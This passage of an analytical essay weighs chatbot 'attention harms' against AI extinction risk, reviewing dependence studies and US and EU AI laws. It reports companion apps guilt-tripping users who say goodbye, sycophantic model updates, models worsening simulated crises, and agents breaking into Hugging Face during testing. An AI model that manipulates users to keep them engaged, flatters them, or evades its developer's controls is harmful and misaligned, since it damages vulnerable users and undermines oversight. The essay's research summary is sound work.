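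The philosopher David Thorstad has identified a possible flaw in this argument. Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* explains that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower, because if humanity faces a 20% risk in every century, people who survive this one will probably not last many more. A post by the Uehiro Oxford Institute gives a version of the model in which the value of each century grows steadily. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r, where v is the value of the present century and r is the risk per century. With r at 20%, removing all of this century's risk is worth five times the value of the present century, which is large but far from astronomical.

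The fourth row applies that formula, counting a century as 8 billion people living for 100 years. The threshold is about 50,000 times higher than in the last row, but about 60 times lower than when only people alive today count. Bostrom's enormous numbers apply again if the risk is high now and later falls close to zero permanently, but nobody knows whether it will.

Uncertainty about attention harms also affects the ranking. The 0.15% in the example is OpenAI's figure for users who show signs of attachment, and many of them may be fine. If only a tenth of them come to severe harm, the attention programme has to cost less than $110,000 to rank first.

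### The 2019 proposal to make recommender systems a priority

Effective altruists have considered something close to attention harms. In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that the movement take up recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. They called the result of optimising this software for clicks and time spent "extremely addictive". They wanted the software to serve what users would choose if they had more information and more time to think.

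Their main argument, however, was about artificial general intelligence rather than addiction. They thought that work on recommender systems would help researchers align it later. Both problems require software to learn what people value from imperfect feedback, and to resist people who try to manipulate it. Recommender systems already had billions of users and were under constant attack from propagandists and spammers, so researchers could quickly find out which methods worked.

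Vendrov and Nixon also estimated the direct harm. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on these services, or 100 million person-years every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the existing ones were depriving users of a million years of healthy life annually. They guessed that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on the problem and that another 100 could solve much of it within a few years.

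They then put their guesses into 80,000 Hours' scoring system, in which two extra points mean a problem is ten times more pressing. The direct harm scored 20 to 23, and the expected help with AI risk scored 23 to 26. At the time, 80,000 Hours gave climate change 20 and AI risk 27. Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

The objection they took most seriously was that companies would solve the problem anyway, so it wasn't neglected. They expected companies to invest heavily in better recommender systems once somebody had shown that these were practical and profitable. A small research field could bring that moment about three years closer. Seven years later, feeds built on what people say they want still look very different from feeds that maximise engagement, so the moment doesn't seem to have come.

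The proposal won third prize, worth $250, in the forum's monthly competition. In *EA Forum Prize winners for May 2019* (2019), the Centre for Effective Altruism praised the proposal's coherent vision but was unsure that fixing feeds would become a major focus of the movement's research.

The comments were more critical. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the evidence of harm and was not convinced that there was a major problem. Two of the four links went to news articles and a third to a paper on what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. Shah also argued that anyone whose real aim was to make advanced AI safe should work on whatever helped most with that, which probably wasn't recommender systems. A Netflix employee didn't know how anyone would measure whether a recommender system was aligned, and pointed out that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time.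 Another commenter called the problem political because the algorithms were already doing what their creators intended.

In a 2021 update to the post, Vendrov and Nixon conceded that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative". They could do so without giving up their proposal because their main argument was about advanced AI. But relying on that argument also left the proposal open to Shah's other criticism.

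Several people tried to revive the idea. *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* suggested that social media companies could use their data to diagnose and perhaps treat addiction, loneliness and depression. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Tristan Harris on its podcast, the host asked listeners to look into the subject themselves, and one wrote *Looking for collaborators after last 80k podcast*. A later post, *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs*, recommended the work to people who thought advanced AI was more than ten years away. It mostly discussed polarisation and propaganda. One commenter was surprised at how little engagement the post got.

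The idea of aligning recommender systems gained more support elsewhere. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, held a workshop on the subject and, according to its *Beyond Engagement*, produced the first bibliography of research on it. The idea has also come back within longtermism. Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* describes a design sketch from Forethought, a research group in Oxford, for systems that show people what they would still endorse days or weeks later.

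Some members of the AI safety community argued for working on this kind of harm, and others gave reasons for doubt that were fair given the evidence in 2019. But those reasons apply less well to chatbots. Shah had distinguished recommender systems from AI that makes plans in new situations, but the companies that build companion-like chatbots now use the same models as agents. 80,000 Hours itself uses a chatbot's flattery of a writer to illustrate a training problem that it fears in much more powerful systems.

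### How neglected attention harms are

Many people already work on attention harms, so one more campaigner would join a crowded field. Child-safety groups, lawyers for bereaved families, state attorneys general and legislators have all taken up chatbots. Most of them have never been involved in effective altruism, so someone who looks only at the AI safety community will badly undercount them.

80,000 Hours also offers a reason why this kind of problem attracts help. Future generations "can't vote, buy things, or stand up for their interests", while parents can do all of these and can also sue. This is a good reason to expect society to deal with harm from chatbots sooner than with the risk of extinction. It is a weaker reason to expect society to neglect a catastrophe that might happen within ten years, because today's voters would die in it too.

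Technical research is the exception, because conference papers on compulsive use are rare. 80,000 Hours gives a problem 6 points for neglectedness if 1,000 people work on it full-time, and 10 points if ten people do. If ten technical researchers work on chatbot dependence, that subject is 100 times more neglected than alignment and control.

This narrows the gap but does not close it. The 300,000 life-years a year in the worked example score about 7 points for scale, compared with the 15 that Vendrov and Nixon used for AI risk. If doubling the effort would solve 10% of the attention problem (6 points) but only 1% of AI risk (4 points), the totals are 23 for attention and 25 for AI risk. That difference makes AI risk ten times more pressing, which is a small lead given how rough the inputs are.

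The calculation overstates how pressing attention harms are, though, because it combines the scale of the whole problem with the neglectedness of one part of it. 80,000 Hours warns against doing this. Better training methods can't help a teenager if the company that makes the chatbot refuses to use them. If research could prevent only a tenth of the harm, attention harms would score 21 and AI risk 25, which would make AI risk 100 times more pressing instead of ten.

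### Objections and replies

Critics object that the probabilities are invented. People who have studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and Bostrom partly accepts the objection, saying that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. Defenders of the argument reply that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the danger, and that it is sensible to stay out of a cave if you can't tell whether there is a hungry lion inside.

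The lion example is a good answer to people who want proof before they worry, but comparing extinction risk with attention harms requires an estimate of how much a particular project changes the probability of extinction. Nobody could observe a change of 2.3 in 10 million, even afterwards. A project might also do harm, for instance by helping companies build powerful AI faster. 80,000 Hours admits that progress on AI risk is much harder to verify than progress on global health. With attention harms, researchers can at least count how many people come to depend on a chatbot before and after a change to it. This makes wasted money easier to notice, though it doesn't make attention harms more important.

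Another objection is that the argument abandons people who are certainly suffering now for people who may never be in danger. 80,000 Hours replies that people who insist on certainty can miss the best chances to do good. It adds that someone who wants to prevent as much of today's suffering as possible would probably work on factory farming or wild animal suffering.

The same is true for someone who cares only about human beings. According to figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, cited by 80,000 Hours, some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. If each of those children gains 50 years, $4.5 million buys the 75,000 life-years in the worked example. A donor who thinks AI will never kill anyone should still give to those charities unless the attention programme costs less than $4.5 million. Most discussions of this subject compare attention harms only with extinction, which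 I think is a mistake.

Donors can support any cause, but many other people have obligations to particular groups. 80,000 Hours accepts that someone might have special obligations to their own country. A consumer regulator has a legal duty to customers whom a company has misled, and it can't spend its budget on alignment research or bed nets instead. A chatbot company also owes something to the people using its product. The argument therefore gives an altruist who can choose any career a reason to work on something other than attention harms, but it doesn't justify OpenAI neglecting its own users.

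A third group of critics finds the extinction scenarios implausible. Yann LeCun has called the worry "preposterous", and the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell are sceptical too. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average. "Superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. Both figures predate ChatGPT's success, and 80,000 Hours expects both groups would now give higher ones.

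The argument holds even at the lower figure. If the risk is 0.38%, a project has to reduce it by about one part in 16,000 to reach the threshold of 2.3 in 10 million. If the risk is 3%, the project has to reduce it by only one part in 128,000. A sceptic can reject the argument by putting the total risk below the threshold itself, but that takes enormous confidence. It is more reasonable to question tractability, that is, whether anybody knows how to reduce the risk.

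### What AI researchers worry about

80,000 Hours cites surveys of AI researchers as evidence that concern about extinction is not a fringe view. In 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. 80,000 Hours reports that the median answer was at least 5%, and that between a third and a half of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave 10% or more. Respondents to the 2024 survey that Alexander cites were slightly more worried.

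Respondents to these questions estimated how likely a disaster is, not which problem should come first, so someone who answered 5% may still think that misinformation deserves more work this year. Grace and her colleagues also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. More than half of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for six of them, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. None of these three is an attention harm or requires AI to escape human control.

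AI researchers as a whole therefore don't share the ranking that 80,000 Hours defends. Many take extinction seriously but also worry about much nearer-term harms. Their concern about false information matches what they publish, since misinformation is among the most common subjects of safety papers. But they are experts on building AI, and a survey of psychiatrists or teachers might produce a very different list.

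## What the evidence on attention harms shows, and why it is hard to collect

Nobody knows how many people have become dependent on a chatbot, or how many of them would have been just as unhappy without one. Experiments provide good evidence that small design choices make people stay longer. The evidence that longer use does lasting damage is much weaker, partly because such damage is so hard to measure.

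### Why dependence is harder to test for than dangerous knowledge

A tester can find out whether a model will help with chemical weapons by asking it for a recipe. If the model gives one, a chemist can check it the same day. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the user, because a working recipe is dangerous no matter who asks for it.

Researchers can't identify dependence from a single exchange. The same offer from a chatbot to keep talking might comfort a widower for an evening, or it might be the hundredth that week to a teenager who has stopped seeing friends. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to follow people for weeks or months, and they need many participants because the same chatbot affects people differently.

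Researchers also have to work out what each person would have done otherwise. Someone who spends an hour with a chatbot might have spent it with a friend, watching television or lying awake. The chatbot does harm if it replaces time with a friend, and perhaps some good if it replaces lying awake.

Time spent is easy to record, but it is a poor measure of harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites video game research in which intensely involved players were better off than lonely people who played more casually.

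The worst outcomes are also rare, which makes them very hard to detect in an ordinary trial. Suppose that 0.10% of people have a psychiatric crisis in a given year without a chatbot and 0.15% have one with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs this many people in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

To detect a rise in the crisis rate from 0.10% to 0.15%, a trial needs about 78,000 people per group, or about 157,000 in total. A trial of 1,000 people would have one or two crises on average, too few to show whether the rate had risen, even though this 50% increase would mean hundreds of thousands of extra crises among 800 million users.

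Universities can't easily recruit 157,000 people for a trial, but a large chatbot company could run one that size on a tiny fraction of its users. The company could suggest breaks to half of them and compare the two groups a year later, without giving anyone a worse product.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

In a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each group used one version of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and had one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or whatever the participant liked).

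The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Their dependence scale covers how distressed people feel when separated from the chatbot and how much they think they need it. Problematic use means excessive and compulsive use with bad consequences.

In the clearest randomised result, people with the text version used it for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 minutes for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. Because the versions were assigned at random, we can conclude that the engaging voice caused about 42% more use than text did. This is direct evidence that a chatbot's manner can increase use, though about two extra minutes a day is not a harm.

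The comparisons of well-being are harder to interpret. Among people who talked for the same amount of time, those who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on the five-point dependence scale than those who used text, and 0.03 points lower on the four-point loneliness scale. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less dependence.

These differences are small, and adjusting for time spent weakens the benefit of random assignment, because voice itself made people use ChatGPT for longer. Someone who types to ChatGPT for six minutes a day is an unusually keen text user, while six minutes is typical for someone using the engaging voice. If keen users are more prone to dependence, the adjustment will make the text version look worse than it is.

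The most widely repeated finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, and spent less time with other people. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people talked to the chatbot more. But the adjustment doesn't account for changes during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot for that reason.

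Across all nine groups, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The trial also provides little evidence about the people who cause most concern. The participants were 40 years old on average, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. They spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the researchers asked for, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. The trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline included any dependence that formed in the first few days.

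In one study, among people who talked to a chatbot for longer, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones. If other studies find the same, researchers who look only at romance and friendship apps will miss some dependent users.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The strongest causal evidence on engagement comes from what happens when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found that they do in roughly 11% to 23% of conversations, depending on the service, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye is therefore a signal to the app that an engaged user is about to leave.

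The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.ai. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and say goodbye. The companions responded to 37% of the 1,200 goodbyes with emotional manipulation. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie, or described physically holding the user back.

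In experiments with 3,300 US adults, these replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. Most people do very little after a goodbye, so even a large multiple can amount to a short time. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so companies can't defend these longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction.

Participants also found the replies manipulative and were more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others. That gives companies a reason to drop the crudest versions. YouTube similarly found that tabloid-style videos didn't benefit it in the long run.

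Nobody in these experiments became dependent, and a few extra messages don't damage anyone's mental health. But the audit shows that developers can easily test one important part of the problem, whether a chatbot pressures people to stay. The test takes five messages from a simulated user, which is hardly more work than asking a chatbot for a weapon recipe, and a developer could run it in an afternoon.

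### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI has the best data on ChatGPT users but has published little of it. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so each share came to about 1.2 million people.

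These numbers show that many people in serious trouble talk to ChatGPT, which is a good reason to make its replies safe. But any product with 800 million users has many suicidal people among them.

As OpenAI warned, small changes in how it measures something this rare can also greatly change the figures. Suppose 0.05% of users are in danger and OpenAI's software finds them all, but wrongly flags 0.10% of everyone else. The company would report 0.15%, and two thirds of the people flagged would not be in danger. The software could also miss people who hide their distress.

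OpenAI could learn much more from its own records by comparing them before and after it changes a model. For example, it could check whether signs of mania or attachment rose when it released the sycophantic version of April 2025 and fell when it withdrew that version a few days later. A few days is too short for dependence to build up, but the company changes its models often and could make the same comparison each time. Outside researchers can't do this without its data.

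The company behind Replika ran an accidental experiment of this kind when it removed erotic role-play from the app. De Freitas and colleagues describe users reacting with something like grief. Researchers define emotional dependence partly by distress at separation, so the episode is evidence that some users were dependent, but it doesn't show how many.

### Why lonely users don't settle the question of cause

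Surveys reach far more people than trials do, including teenagers. In 2026 Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion, and they reported more loneliness than the others did (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

The researchers warned that their results can't show whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both. A large gap can appear even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of them try an AI companion, as do a quarter of the others. About 46% of those who tried one would then be lonely, compared with 22% of those who didn't.

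| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI companion | 150 | 175 | 46% |
| Don't use one | 150 | 525 | 22% |

Users are twice as likely to be lonely, purely because lonely people are more likely to try the product. Suppose the companion then helps 30 of the 150 lonely users stop being lonely. The share among users falls to 37%, which is still far above 22%. A survey like Gallup's could therefore show that users are lonelier whether AI companions were reducing loneliness or making it worse.

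Other circumstances may matter too. Young people who had no strong friendships, online or in person, were particularly likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. Someone in that position might be lonely and have nobody but a chatbot to ask for advice. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly or randomly assign some of them to use a companion chatbot less.

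The survey suggests that AI has not yet replaced friendship for most young people, since around 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Among those who had an AI companion, almost half of Australians called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

Younger children use chatbots as well. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds in a survey by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents about technology, had used one. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when the psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state, two to four children in a typical classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Nobody knows how many would have said the same about a video game or a dog, but a four-week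 trial on 40-year-olds is least informative about users this young.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Some people feel better after talking to a chatbot. In an earlier experiment by De Freitas and other colleagues, 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes every day for a week. This eased their loneliness, mainly because they felt heard. Fang and colleagues also cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and one in which chatbots may have helped prevent suicides.

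Reviews of the research find both benefits and harms. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links heavy emotional use of chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse symptoms and suicidal acts, and also lists short-term reductions in loneliness among the possible benefits. The article's headline says chatbots appear to be causing serious harm, but the paper only draws links from existing studies.

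The evidence of benefit has the same weaknesses as the evidence of harm. A week-long study can show whether chatbot users feel heard, but not whether they will still be calling their friends a year later. A chatbot could also relieve loneliness while reducing users' contact with other people.

The benefits and harms may also fall on different people. *Lonely by design*, a policy paper from the research institute ISIS Malaysia, concludes that the harms are concentrated among heavy users and people with little social support. It also links poor well-being to seeing a chatbot as a friend. But Fang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw chatbots as more humanlike often had better social health. Both findings are correlations, and nobody has yet explained why they disagree.

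If the harms are concentrated in a few users, an average can hide them. Suppose a companion app makes 95 users slightly happier and five much worse off. A trial that reports only the average could find a small benefit, and a regulator who relied on it would overlook the five users who were harmed.

### The unresolved dispute over social media

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, replied that most of the data are correlations. In her reading, studies that follow teenagers over time suggest that those who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently.

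Researchers also dispute the size of the effect. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Critics, including Haidt, replied that combining television, games and social media hid a stronger link among girls who use social media heavily.

Experiments haven't settled how much harm social media does. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This is evidence of a small harm to adults, but not of the effect on 13-year-olds. The experiment also can't show what would happen if a whole school gave up social media together, since someone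 who leaves alone may miss what their friends are doing online.

The products changed while researchers studied them. ISIS Malaysia points out that feeds now show less from friends and more from strangers, and says this encourages passive scrolling, which it links to loneliness. We can therefore learn little about TikTok from a study of Facebook in 2012. Passive scrolling also doesn't always feel bad. Six in ten of the young people in Gallup's survey often or always scroll when they are lonely, and those who do find it about as helpful as others find spending time with people in person.

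Confident claims about social media weakened when researchers used better methods, which is a good reason to wait for such methods before accepting similar claims about chatbots. Much of the early evidence on chatbots again consists of surveys in which heavy users are unhappier, and companies again hold the best data. OpenAI has already replaced the ChatGPT model that Fang and colleagues tested.

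Others draw the opposite lesson. Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, wants research and policy on AI to move faster and in step, to avoid repeating what happened with social media. A generation grew up using social media feeds while academics argued about their effects, and if Haidt is right, the delay did a great deal of damage.

Chatbots should be easier to study than social media in one respect, because people mostly use them alone and a person who stops doesn't lose touch with friends who continue. An experiment that randomly limits some people's use would therefore come much closer to measuring the full effect than it would for social media. If companies and researchers run such experiments early, they could avoid a repeat of the dispute over social media.

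### Attempts to build tests

Long trials are too slow for a company that releases a new model every few months. Some researchers are therefore trying to build tests that simulate vulnerable users. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 real cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They went through these steps:

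1. They used GPT-5 to describe what the chatbot did in each case and what happened to the user.
2. They had GPT-5 write new versions of each case for people of different ages, sexes and incomes, which produced 2,160 scenarios.
3. They wrote the user's side of each conversation so that the person gradually got worse, following stages that clinicians use. For addiction, these run from excessive use through failed attempts to stop to chronic dependence.
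4. They ran every scenario with four models, which gave 8,640 conversations.
5. They had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each reply made harm more likely, less likely or neither.

About 37% of the graded replies made things worse, 53% made them better, and 10% made no difference. In some high-risk scenarios, certain models made things worse more than 70% of the time. The models also tended to do worse with elderly users, a group that most discussion of chatbots and mental health leaves out.

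The 37% doesn't estimate how often chatbots harm people, because every simulated user was heading for a crisis, while most real users ask about everyday things such as recipes or spreadsheets. The script also made the user deteriorate whatever the chatbot replied, so the test can find bad replies but can't show that they would have made a real person worse.

A more basic problem is that the grader saw only the scenario and the latest exchange, although the tested models saw the whole conversation. A sympathetic reply that would be fine once but harmful the fiftieth time would therefore pass. The researchers rightly criticise existing tests for the same flaw of judging one reply at a time. They graded this way to keep the judgements independent, and a future version could grade whole conversations as well. Having clinicians check a large sample of the grades would also help, since models from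 one company wrote the scenarios, took the test and marked it.

Even so, developers can use the method to test a model before release. Companies have already built large tests of how chatbots handle health questions, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, which uses 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by doctors. The only obstacle to building a test of dependence on the same scale is that nobody has agreed how a chatbot should respond when a lonely person has talked to it for three hours and wants to continue.

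### The Chapel Hill agenda

In October 2026, researchers tried to agree on what to study at the first annual conference on AI's effects on human psychology, which the AI Psychological Research Coalition held at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, described psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups gathering there. Organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, and the speakers included Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer.

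According to SmarterArticles, the coalition chose seven research areas: overreliance and dependency (including "addictive-like" use), mental illness, thinking and learning, relationships, emotions and identity, how people form beliefs, and child development. The coalition also plans shared research infrastructure and a literature review that it will keep up to date. Some of the policy and health organisations promised to work with psychologists on safety tests.

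A shared list of topics won't by itself fix the problems with the evidence, because researchers already know that they should study dependence. They lack access to user data, the money to follow people for years, and a way to run randomised experiments as large as those the companies can run. The coalition wants to work with industry, and there is some precedent for this. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, reports on a 2025 Stanford workshop that Anthropic helped to organise and that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI attended. But attending a workshop is a much smaller commitment for a company than giving researchers access to its records.

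The AI Psychological Research Coalition also has a point of view. Its founders include two campaigning groups, the Center for Humane Technology and Fairplay for Kids, and its literature review describes itself as a bridge between research and advocacy. Its *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced an agenda to address AI's psychological harms, and the title does not mention benefits. Researchers with strong views can still do good work if they commit to their methods in advance, as De Freitas and colleagues did for their experiments.

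Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, one of the conference's partners, said "we are in a public health emergency" and added that even the companies don't understand the psychological damage their products can do. If that is true, it is hard to see how anyone can know that the damage amounts to an emergency. The institute's partnership is still notable, because it means the group behind the 2023 pause letter was helping to promote research on attention harms.

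More cautious institutions have also asked for better evidence. Experts at a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 recommended treating generative AI, including general-purpose assistants, as a public mental health concern and tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.

### Whether weak evidence justifies less attention

Evidence about catastrophic risk is also indirect, because researchers have only expert forecasts, tests of what models can do, and precursors such as the Hugging Face breach. A test may show that a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but not how many people would try or how many would succeed. Anyone who dismissed risks because the evidence was weak would have to dismiss catastrophic risk before attention harms.

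People who work on catastrophic risk have a good reason to act on such evidence, since a catastrophe might kill everyone who could learn from it. With attention harms, a company can change a chatbot, compare the results and change it back. This difference justifies asking for more evidence before restricting chatbots than before restricting access to weapon recipes.

The difficulty of collecting evidence on attention harms doesn't justify collecting less of it. Technical researchers have published almost nothing on dependence, and companies have released only a few numbers about it. Citing the resulting gap as a reason to work on something else would be circular. Research on attention harms is also unusually worthwhile because researchers can run experiments. They could answer a question about these harms with a trial of 157,000 users, whereas no amount of forecasting will answer a comparable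 question about extinction.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the proposed measure. The case against guilt-tripping users who say goodbye is already strong, because the tactic keeps them in the conversation without giving them anything they enjoy, and a company loses little by stopping. A strict daily limit for every adult needs more evidence. It might protect some heavy users but take away other people's only company at night, and researchers can't tell from the studies so far which group is larger.

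## What AI laws count as harm, and what regulators have done about chatbots

US states have passed far more laws on chatbots than on AI catastrophes. But they cover the two subjects in separate statutes, and the statutes people usually call AI safety laws define harm in a way that excludes almost every attention harm.

### What three states call a catastrophe

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

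*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, those duties apply to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

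Under SB 53, a foreseeable risk is catastrophic only if it passes three tests:

1. The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
2. All of this harm would come from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model would do one of three things. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

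The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same tests, almost word for word. The three laws differ more in how states enforce them. Illinois is the only state to require outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

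| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

Legislators changed the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe. A draft of SB 53 that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed set the threshold at more than 100 people. New York's law also started at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), before the state adopted California's revised figure. The exact number hardly matters for attention harms, because even a threshold of two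 deaths would exclude suicides that happen one at a time.

The laws are also narrow on the dangers they target. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, apparently without injuring anyone, so these rules may not have required the company to report the break-in.

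California's legislators deliberately focused on catastrophic risks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns", a list that doesn't mention attention harms either.

### How the EU defines harm

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can do this. Developers that sign the code must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

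Signatories also have to look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that these include risks to public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being. Widespread dependence on a chatbot could count as a risk to public health, but only if the developer chooses to list it, while every developer has to list weapons.

The code covers harmful manipulation, which sounds close to an attention harm. Like Google's manipulation threshold, this part of the code is mainly about large populations or people who make important decisions, so it doesn't fit companion chatbots very well.

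The AI Act's ban on manipulation is a better fit. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Chalkidis and Søgaard are partly right that the Act covers only intentional techniques. A manipulative technique has to be purposeful, but the distortion can be its objective or just its effect, and the ban on exploiting vulnerable people doesn't mention purpose. The Act's preamble also includes harms that accumulate over time. Regulators could therefore use Article 5 against a product that slowly makes teenagers dependent, but they would have to prove significant harm, which is difficult with the evidence so far.

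### Sixty suicides and a million dependent users

A hypothetical case shows how much these definitions matter. Suppose a frontier developer runs a popular chatbot, and over one year 60 users in different places kill themselves after long conversations in which the chatbot encouraged them to do so. Another million users become dependent on it. Suppose investigators agree that the chatbot materially contributed to every death, though this would be very hard to prove in practice.

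Sixty deaths are enough for SB 53's first test, but the case fails the second because the deaths came from 60 separate incidents rather than one. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", so a few of the million dependent users might count if they spent weeks in hospital, but ordinary dependence almost certainly wouldn't.

The case would fail the third test even if a lawyer persuaded a court that the single incident was the release of a faulty update. That argument has some merit, since OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 reached everyone within days. But the chatbot gave no help with weapons and attacked no computers. Encouraging suicide is a separate crime in California from murder or assault, and SB 53's list doesn't include it. A chatbot that flatters a suicidal user is usually doing what its training rewarded, so it would be hard to argue that it had evaded its developer's control,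 though a lawyer could argue this about a chatbot that ignored its safety training.

The case would therefore fall outside all three state laws for two independent reasons, and deleting the words "single incident" would remove only one of them.

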